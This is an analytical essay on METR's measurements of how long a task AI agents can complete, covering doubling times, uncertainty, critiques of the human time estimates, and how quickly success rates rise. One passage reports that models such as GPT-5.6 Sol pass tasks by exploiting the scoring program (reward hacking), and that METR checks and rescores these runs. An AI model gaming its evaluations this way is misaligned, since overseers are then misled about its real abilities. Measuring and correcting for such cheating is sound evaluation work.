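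METR's interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. The rows for the same period cover mostly the same models, so they differ mainly because of the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, changing the tasks raises estimated growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. METR considers the new collection better but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably measure a slightly different trend. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time hardly depends on the collection. It is 196 days on the original tasks with the 2025 models included, and the same when METR uses the new results for every model that has them.

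*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents tests of public models on work that could speed up AI research. The best-known results have reached the public through the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new task collection, Time Horizon 2, adds tasks with much longer estimated times and some open-ended ones that METR's staff had to judge themselves.

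The two figures fit the earlier series reasonably well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours to 40 between February and September 2026, doubling about every four months. But a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that METR reported in January. This is poor evidence of a slowdown, because the January revision changed the same figure by 20 days without any change in the technology. Faisal gives no uncertainty interval for either number, so it is unclear how much a difference of three weeks means.

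### Why the newest figures are so uncertain

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models mostly failed. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before. This narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

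The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Lee points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that nobody can tell whether the jump was real or due to chance. David Rein of METR, one of the researchers behind the original study, has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

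The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 shows that very little evidence can separate one time horizon from another twice as long. Doubling the horizon, with the slope unchanged, would raise the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 43% to 53%, or about three more successes among 31 tasks. Shorter tasks also help determine the curve, so the actual estimate depends less on those few results than this example suggests, but a handful of long tasks still has a large influence. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, so the result for Claude Mythos Preview is best understood as a lower limit.

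Most of the long tasks also have no measured human time. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyze METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and count 29% of all 228 tasks as relying on an expert's estimate. Faisal reports that the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates. Estimates are hard to avoid because timing people on long tasks takes so much labor. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so one 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and several of the attempts might fail.

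Errors in estimated task times distort the doubling time only if the percentage error changes with task length. Suppose estimators overstate longer tasks by more, so that a task that really takes twice as long as another is estimated to take 2.2 times as long. When a model's true time horizon doubles, its measured horizon then grows by log₂ 2.2, or 1.14 doublings, so a measured doubling time of four months would really be about four and a half. An error that grows this steadily would be hard to notice because the points would still lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

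A similar problem may have affected the results when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bugs from public software projects. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code would need. The horizon on this test also grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too short, especially for the easier tasks. This would exaggerate how much longer the hard tasks are than the easy ones and make the horizon appear to grow faster.

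Cheating by the models has become a third source of error. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, has several people check the suspicious ones, and changes the scores where necessary. Cheating was the largest source of error for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June 2026 result for that model was about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

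These two figures are more than four doublings apart, which is over a year and a half of progress. The higher figure is far longer than any of the tasks, the longest of which took 30 hours in the original collection, so it relies entirely on extending the fitted curve. The lower figure is more relevant to automation, because someone would have to redo any work the model faked. It may still understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

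### Objections to the human times

The METR graph has greatly influenced people outside the field, and critics have focused on the people whose completion times METR used to measure task length. In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, an online magazine about AI, Witkin objects that METR's human sample was small and unrepresentative and that its tasks are unrealistic.

People attempted each task only about four times, and almost half of the longer attempts failed, so many task lengths must depend on two or three successful attempts. The random errors from such small samples partly cancel out across many tasks, and the bootstrap accounts for some of the remaining uncertainty by resampling the tasks. But it can't detect a bias that affects everyone METR hired.

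Kwa and colleagues found one such bias. They compared how long different people took to make a small number of changes that METR needed in its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the staff's times predicted.

METR responds to this kind of objection by specifying more exactly whose time it measures. It defines a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and accepts that someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. By this definition, a 12-hour horizon covers work that would take an experienced insider between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. If insiders are faster by the same factor on short and long tasks, the doubling time is unaffected, but their work becomes automatable later than it appears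 from the graph. With a doubling time of 131 days, the delay is 10 months if insiders are 5 times faster and 18 months if they are 18 times faster.

It is unclear whether the ratio is constant. Knowing a project probably saves more time on some kinds of work than on others, and METR's comparison covered too few changes to show how the saving varies with length. Witkin's objection is therefore strong against reading the horizon as hours of an experienced employee's work. It is weaker against the doubling time, but still casts some doubt on it.

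METR also accepts much of the criticism about realism. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. To see whether this affected the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and the messier half showed no sign of a plateau. This supports METR's view that realism affects how well models perform more than how quickly they improve, but only for tasks that a program can score.

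### Whether time is a good measure of difficulty

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that the time people need for a task is a poor measure of its difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a person several minutes, but a pocket calculator does it almost instantly. For decades, computers could not recognise faces, which people do in an instant. If the time a task takes people were unrelated to how hard it is for language models, the time horizon would have no clear meaning.

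METR replies that the two are related in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original study, describes the time a task takes humans as a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed. In the study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR suggests this is because agents have more trouble carrying out a long series of steps than finding the knowledge or skill for any one of them.

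Failed runs give this explanation some support. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its failures, the GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2. A model that can't recover from a mistake has more chances to get stuck on a long task than on a short one. But the samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

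The 80% figure also needs care because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and over such a range almost any sensible measure of size would predict success fairly well. It is harder to show that length predicts success among tasks of similar length, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for models. The success curve also has a visible break at about one minute, where the single-step tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

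Nguyen and Fithian tested the scale more directly by estimating how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI from the results of 26 models. They let the relation between difficulty and human time take any shape as long as longer tasks didn't become easier on average. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found this nearly true over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that they weren't fitting accidents in the data, they tested their curves on results they had held back, and these curves made better predictions than METR's.

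This gives Marcus and Davis's objection limited support. Human time was still a good guide to difficulty overall, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But their result matters for the recent doubling times. The best models' horizon rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, crossing almost the whole flat stretch. Some of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may have come from how easy that stretch was to cross. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since December 2024, which has taken place above 30 minutes, where the scale is much more even.

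Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that a straight line on a chart can't prove that the underlying ability grows at any particular rate, because no measure of AI capability has units that are all the same size, the way degrees Celsius are. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than doubling it from eight to sixteen.

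His argument is a good reason to be careful about saying "AI capability is growing exponentially", since what has been doubling is task length, measured in time. This matters less for automation. A company that wants to hand over a two-day programming job needs to know how often a model completes jobs of that length, not how much cleverer the model had to become.

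## How quickly a task goes from mostly failed to mostly done

A doubling time measures how quickly the length of the longest feasible task grows. A worker or an employer would instead notice how long a particular task takes to go from mostly failed to mostly done. That time depends on both the doubling time and the slope, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two fields with the same doubling time can therefore have different slopes, so that a task takes two years to make this change in one field and ten years in the other.

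### From doubling time to crossing time

A task keeps its length while newer models bring longer time horizons. In METR's formula, every doubling of the horizon adds the slope, β, to the log-odds of success on that task. Going from 10% to 90% requires a gain of 4.39 in log-odds. With a doubling time d, the crossing therefore takes

(4.39 / β) × d.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope on the original software tasks at roughly 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With a doubling time of 4 months, the crossing takes 7.3 doublings, or about 29 months. With a doubling time of 7 months it takes more than four years. The same method gives the time between any two success rates:

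| Change in success rate | Log-odds gained | Doublings at a slope of 0.6 | Time at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 4.39 | 7.3 | 29 months |
| 20% to 80% | 2.77 | 4.6 | 18 months |
| 50% to 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 9 months |
| 50% to 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 31 months |

The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of three minutes.

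All of this assumes that the slope stays the same as models improve. METR found that it was consistent across weak and strong models on its own tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one slope shared by all models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a separate slope for each. The average slope is therefore a better guide than any single model's, which a few odd results can change a great deal.

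Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.4 and a crossing time of more than three and a half years. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. When METR counted all the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.64 and a crossing time of a little over two years.

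Errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the curve too, because they mix easier and harder tasks at every length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. One correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR can't rule out that either effect is zero. Both corrections make the curve steeper, so 29 months is more likely too long than too short. The data are also sparse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of that year.

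### A single task can cross faster than the average

The success curve is an average over many tasks of the same length. Suppose each task went from always failing to always succeeding when one new model came out, but different tasks switched with different models. The average would still rise smoothly over 29 months, but someone whose job depended on one of those tasks would see a sudden change.

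METR's repeated runs suggest that a model often either succeeds every time or fails every time on a given task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been. The paper also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an even chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% chance per run, and at a slope of 0.6 the tasks would have to be nearly seven times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Some of the agreement between runs may be spurious, since runs launched together can share a technical fault.

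Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) allows tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty and estimates how much they vary. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon is about one hour, Moss puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, compared with METR's 15 minutes. At 4 months per doubling, the crossing time is about 25 months using METR's figure and about 19 months using Moss's, assuming the 50% horizon is the same in both analyses.

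For a task picked at random from all those of a given length, Moss's 80% horizon for the same model is only 0.8 minutes, because very hard tasks lower the average. METR staff objected that their curve already includes this variation, since they fit it to every task. Moss withdrew a claim that METR reports results for typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects that Moss's are shorter because Moss's model treats estimated human times the same as measured ones. Presenting the 80% horizon beside the 50% horizon, as is usual, therefore makes it look much more certain than it is.

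### Why success falls with length

A long task has more steps at which something can go wrong. If a model has a chance p of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is then

n = ln s / ln p,

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show. For a success rate of 50%, this gives:

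| Success per step | Feasible number of steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the errors and doubles the feasible task length. On a test of single steps, this is a gain of half a percentage point, which could look like stalling progress. If the error rate per step keeps halving at regular intervals, the time horizon grows exponentially while scores on short tests barely change.

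Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge to check how closely models follow this rule. The model receives a list of many five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but its chance of still having the right total fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

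The model's accuracy fell because its mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, and the more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, correct history well, but they also did worse after errors. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when the whole history was wrong.

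Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in one reply. In late 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's success rate per step would be 99.99% and Claude's 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would let GPT-5 add five times as many numbers. But in this experiment one wrong sum makes the later totals wrong too, whereas a programmer can often find and fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long jobs.

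### A constant failure rate or a logistic curve

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because tripling the length of a task with an 80% chance of success lowers that chance to about 50% (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

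Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. It didn't fit the results for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from errors, or that the results mixed people of different ability.

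In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. The choice of curve changes the crossing time, as these figures for a doubling time of 4 months show:

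| Success curve | 10% to 50% | 50% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 15 months | 15 months | 29 months |
| Constant failure rate | 7 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |

The logistic and Weibull curves give almost the same total, so the estimate of two to three years depends little on which one is used. The choice matters much more at very high success rates. Ord notes that the two fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curves put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that the logistic curves give. METR's data therefore can't show when AI will do a task reliably enough for its work to go unchecked.

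Ord's newer conclusion is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but a mix of easier and harder tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, half have one of eight hours, and the failure rate is constant within each task. An agent would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, with nearly all the completed eight-hour tasks coming from the easier half. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, an agent that completed 71% of one-hour tasks would complete only 6% of eight-hour tasks. The failure rate in the mixture therefore seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

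Zhao proves that no success curve of this kind can separate the two explanations, but shows that repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The curve for two successes should be the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of length. A failure rate that falls during the task would produce a larger shift. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao finds a shift of less than one doubling, which is evidence against a falling rate. A small shift could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and the result for the newer tasks depends on whether METR measured or estimated the human times. Experiments that vary the length of the same task would settle the question better than more runs of the existing tasks.

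### A much flatter curve for written work

The largest study outside software of how success relates to task length is by Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group. They began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which were 11,768 of the 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of about 150 words or less that contained everything needed to do the task. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered them in no more than 700 words.

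People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take and graded five answers to it. They weren't told that AI had written the answers. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the responses they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible times. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Half of the examples would take a person less than 2.75 hours, but some would take more than a week.

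Overall, models gave answers that a manager would accept without edits on 60% of tasks, and this success rate hardly depended on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, so the fitted success rate was 63% for one-hour tasks, 57% for ten-hour tasks and 50% for hundred-hour tasks. Newer models did better by about the same amount at every length. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the success rate of frontier models on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%.

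Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which AI gets gradually better at almost everything. They contrast it with "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master tasks of one length after another. They also fitted a curve to each of 22 job families, 12 of which appear here:

| Job family | Success rate | Average length | Change in log-odds per tenfold length |
|---|---|---|---|
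| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours | −0.24 |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours | −0.18 |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Education | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
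| Office and administration | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Health practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | +0.06 |

The other ten families had success rates between 57% and 68%. The high score for repair work covers only written tasks, such as maintenance reports, because the study left out purely physical tasks. Task length explains part of the differences between families. If computing tasks had the same average length as office tasks, their success rate would rise by roughly 5 points, compared with the 8-point gap between the two families.

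In about half of the families, including the last three in the table, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length may still matter in those jobs. The legal estimate, for example, uses only 600 grades, and its margin of error includes a slope as steep as the one for computing. Mertens and colleagues found broadly similar improvement across the families, with a few exceptions, which gives little support to the idea that AI masters written work one occupation at a time.

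### A short doubling time with a slow crossing

Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task frontier models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's usual figures. But because the curve is flat, the success rate on a task would still take about 11 years to rise from 10% to 90% at that pace.

Both figures come from the same fitted equation. For frontier models, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308. Tenfold is 3.32 doublings, so each doubling lowers them by 0.093. Newer models gain 0.411 in log-odds per year, which offsets one doubling in 0.093/0.411 years, or 2.7 months. But going from mostly failed to mostly done requires a gain of 4.39, which takes 4.39/0.411 years, or 10.7 years. Combining the 2.7-month doubling time with the slightly flatter slope for all 41 models would give about 12 years.

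When models' success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small increase in the chance of success on each task greatly extends the task length at which models reach, say, a 60% success rate. Mertens and colleagues warn about this effect and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

Odds allow a fairer comparison because the slope cancels out. For any task, going from a 10% to a 90% success rate multiplies the odds of success by 81, which is 6.3 doublings. The table also applies this to the rates of progress found for chess, ImageNet and OpenAI's research tasks.

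| Task | Odds of success doubled every | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, up to the best human | 2.8 years | 18 years |
| Written tasks in the MIT study | 1.7 years | 11 years |
| ImageNet, 2012–2015 | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| METR's software tasks, at a slope of 0.6 and 4 months per doubling | 4.6 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | 4.6 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | 3.8 months | 24 months |

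OpenAI's estimates of its own agents' performance agree with METR's results, even though they don't use METR's tasks or its curve. This agreement makes it more believable that tasks in software and AI research go from mostly failed to mostly done in two to three years.

The 11-year figure for written work is more hypothetical, because few of these tasks started near a 10% success rate. In spring 2024, the fitted success rates of frontier models already ranged from 44% on tasks of about five days to 67% on tasks of about six minutes. A task that starts at 60% takes 4.4 years to reach 90%. If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues project that success rates on most of the tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. The projected range is 85% to 96% for answers as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for answers better than that. They treat these figures as an upper bound,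 since growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

### Why the two slopes differ

METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length equals 2.0 per tenfold increase, about seven times the 0.27 in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues compare their result with a smaller slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling, which they got by refitting METR's data themselves. They don't state whether they fitted a single curve to all of METR's models, which would flatten the slope considerably because the models' horizons range from seconds to hours. METR's slope is therefore at least four times the MIT study's, and probably more.

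Pooling the models doesn't explain the flat curve in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each model, and with few exceptions these were no steeper. METR's very short tasks don't explain its steep curve either, since leaving them out lowered the refitted slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

Noisy task lengths are a more serious possibility, because the graders in the MIT study only guessed how long each task would take. When Mertens and colleagues added artificial errors to the task lengths, it took a typical error of a factor of 5.5 to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. METR's figures for expert estimates imply a typical error of about a factor of two. Ordinary workers may guess less accurately than METR's experts, but probably not by that much, so noise can explain some of the gap but not most of it.

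The 700-word limit may have hurt answers to long tasks most, which would have made the curve steeper, but 84% of the answers were under 600 words. More importantly, a task that fits into a 150-word prompt and a 700-word answer differs from most work that takes a week, because the model never has to open files, discover that its first approach has failed, or wait for a colleague's reply. A person might need days to gather the material for a training plan, but the model gets all of it at once and only has to write the plan. METR's agents, by contrast, have to get through a long series of actions whose results depend on one another.

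METR found the same effect in tests that ask questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour. A longer video doesn't require many more steps, because most questions concern only a few moments in it. METR leaves a test out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because length then predicts success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. The slope in the MIT study is about 0.09, so by this standard its 2.7-month doubling time shouldn't be compared with METR's.

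The subject of a task seems to matter less than how clear-cut it is. Computing tasks in the MIT study had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, close to the average for all jobs and far below the 2.0 for METR's tasks, which also come from computing. The researchers suspect that METR's tasks are more clear-cut, such as finding a particular bug, while most office tasks have many acceptable answers.

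Grading is the explanation they examine least. A program that runs tests gives the same verdict every time, but a person judging a plan may be generous or strict. *Rising Tides*, a blog post by a non-specialist, suggests that graders may have tired or been more lenient on long tasks, which would hide a real decline. Nobody has tested this. Even random errors would matter, because they pull every success rate towards 50%. If graders gave the wrong verdict one time in five, a true success rate of 67% would appear as 60%, and the measured slope and yearly gain would be a little more than half their true size. The true crossing from 10% to 90% would then take about six years, instead of the 11 that the measured rates imply. Having several people grade the same answers would show how large this effect is.

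The curve is probably flat mainly because each task was given in a single prompt, and partly because of noise in the task lengths and grades. The MIT results are therefore a better guide to written tasks that someone has prepared for the model than to whole projects in the same occupations.

### Sudden abilities and pass-or-fail scoring

An earlier dispute about language models was similar, but concerned model size instead of time. In 2022, Wei and co-authors argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger and are hard to predict from smaller models' performance. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and co-authors replied that at least part of this abruptness could come from how researchers scored the answers.

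Arithmetic shows how. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, gets each digit right with the same independent chance, and scores a point only if all ten are right:

| Chance per digit | Chance for the whole number |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, the score stays close to zero, and the model seems unable to do the task. As accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 99%, the score climbs from 11% to 90%. A researcher who counted correct digits would have seen steady improvement all along. The same compounding makes long tasks hard.

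Schaeffer's argument is a good reason not to treat a low pass-or-fail score as proof that a model has made no progress. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a sudden jump in that score, since a bank can't use an account number with even one wrong digit. Automation thresholds are pass-or-fail by definition, so crossing one can cause a real jump in how much work people can hand over.

Harvey's legal test, which counts a job as complete only if the work meets every criterion, may be approaching such a jump. If a job has 60 independent criteria, raising the success rate per criterion from the leading model's 96.3% to 99.8% would raise the share of completed jobs from about 10% to 90%. That requires the odds of meeting each criterion to grow about 22-fold, which would take around 21 months if they doubled as quickly as the odds of success have on METR's software tasks, and about seven and a half years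 at the pace measured in the MIT study.

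## Whether the growth is exponential, flattening or accelerating

The crossing times above assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Besides linear and exponential growth, researchers have compared METR's measurements with a logistic curve and a hyperbola. The logistic curve, applied here to the horizon itself instead of the success rate, begins like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The hyperbola speeds up so much that it reaches infinity on a particular date.

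### METR's comparison of curves

METR fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each curve has to pass through GPT-2 (2 seconds in February 2019) and o3 (110 minutes in April 2025). GPT-4 came out about two-thirds of the way between them, and the three curves give it very different horizons:

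| Curve | Horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |
| METR's measurement | 3.5 minutes |

The exponential is off by a factor of two and the others by a factor of more than 20. This hyperbola would also have reached infinity about a day after o3's release. The comparison is strong evidence against linear growth and against such extreme acceleration, but a gentler acceleration could still fit.

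METR had a different reason for setting the logistic curve aside. The curve's formula is

h(t) = C / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/d)),

where C is the ceiling, d is the early doubling time, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the horizon gains hours fastest. Long before t₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to C × 2^((t − t₀)/d), an ordinary exponential. If C is twice as high and t₀ comes one doubling time later, this early part stays the same. Data from the early part therefore can't reveal the ceiling. METR argues that there has been no sign of a slowdown, and that without one, tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings.

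A slowdown is hard to see even while it is happening. A logistic curve is below its initial exponential by only 20% two doubling times before the inflection point, by 33% one doubling time before, and by 50% at the inflection point. METR's confidence interval for a recent model typically runs from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, so a single model could hardly reveal a slowdown before the inflection point. METR was right not to estimate a ceiling, but the lack of visible slowing is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

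### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the most detailed argument for a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR's own logistic fit had put the inflection far in the future, but theirs put it on 6 June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and didn't claim to have proved it.

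The difference comes largely from how they measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so an error of 20 minutes counts equally for every model. For example, a curve might give GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of 2 seconds, which is 30 times too long, and GPT-5 a horizon of 117 minutes instead of the 137 that METR first measured, which is only 15% too short. The squared error for GPT-5 is then more than 400 times the one for GPT-2 if measured in minutes, but less than 1/400 of it if measured in logarithms.

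A fit to raw minutes gives almost no weight to the models from 2019 to 2023, during which the horizon grew a hundredfold, and depends on the few models released since late 2024. Over so short a period, an exponential and the steep middle of an S-curve look much alike. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better here, because exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period, and because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon.

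Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they fitted their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

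They also gave a reason to expect a plateau. In their model, a system's horizon is the product of two abilities. Base ability comes from general training on large amounts of data, and reasoning ability comes from later training in working through a problem step by step before answering. The formula is

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. They multiplied the two because reasoning is worth more to a strong base model than to a weak one. When each ability followed its own logistic curve, base ability had its inflection on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. According to this model, AI kept improving quickly after 2024 because reasoning took off as base ability levelled off.

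Two other versions of the model, fitted in the same way, had larger errors than the logistic version, which scored 204. The version with flexible piecewise curves scored 512, and the one with two exponentials scored 2,875. With γ₂ close to zero, the double exponential can reproduce METR's curve, which scored 340. Its error was much larger only because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons, so these scores are weak evidence about which curve fits best.

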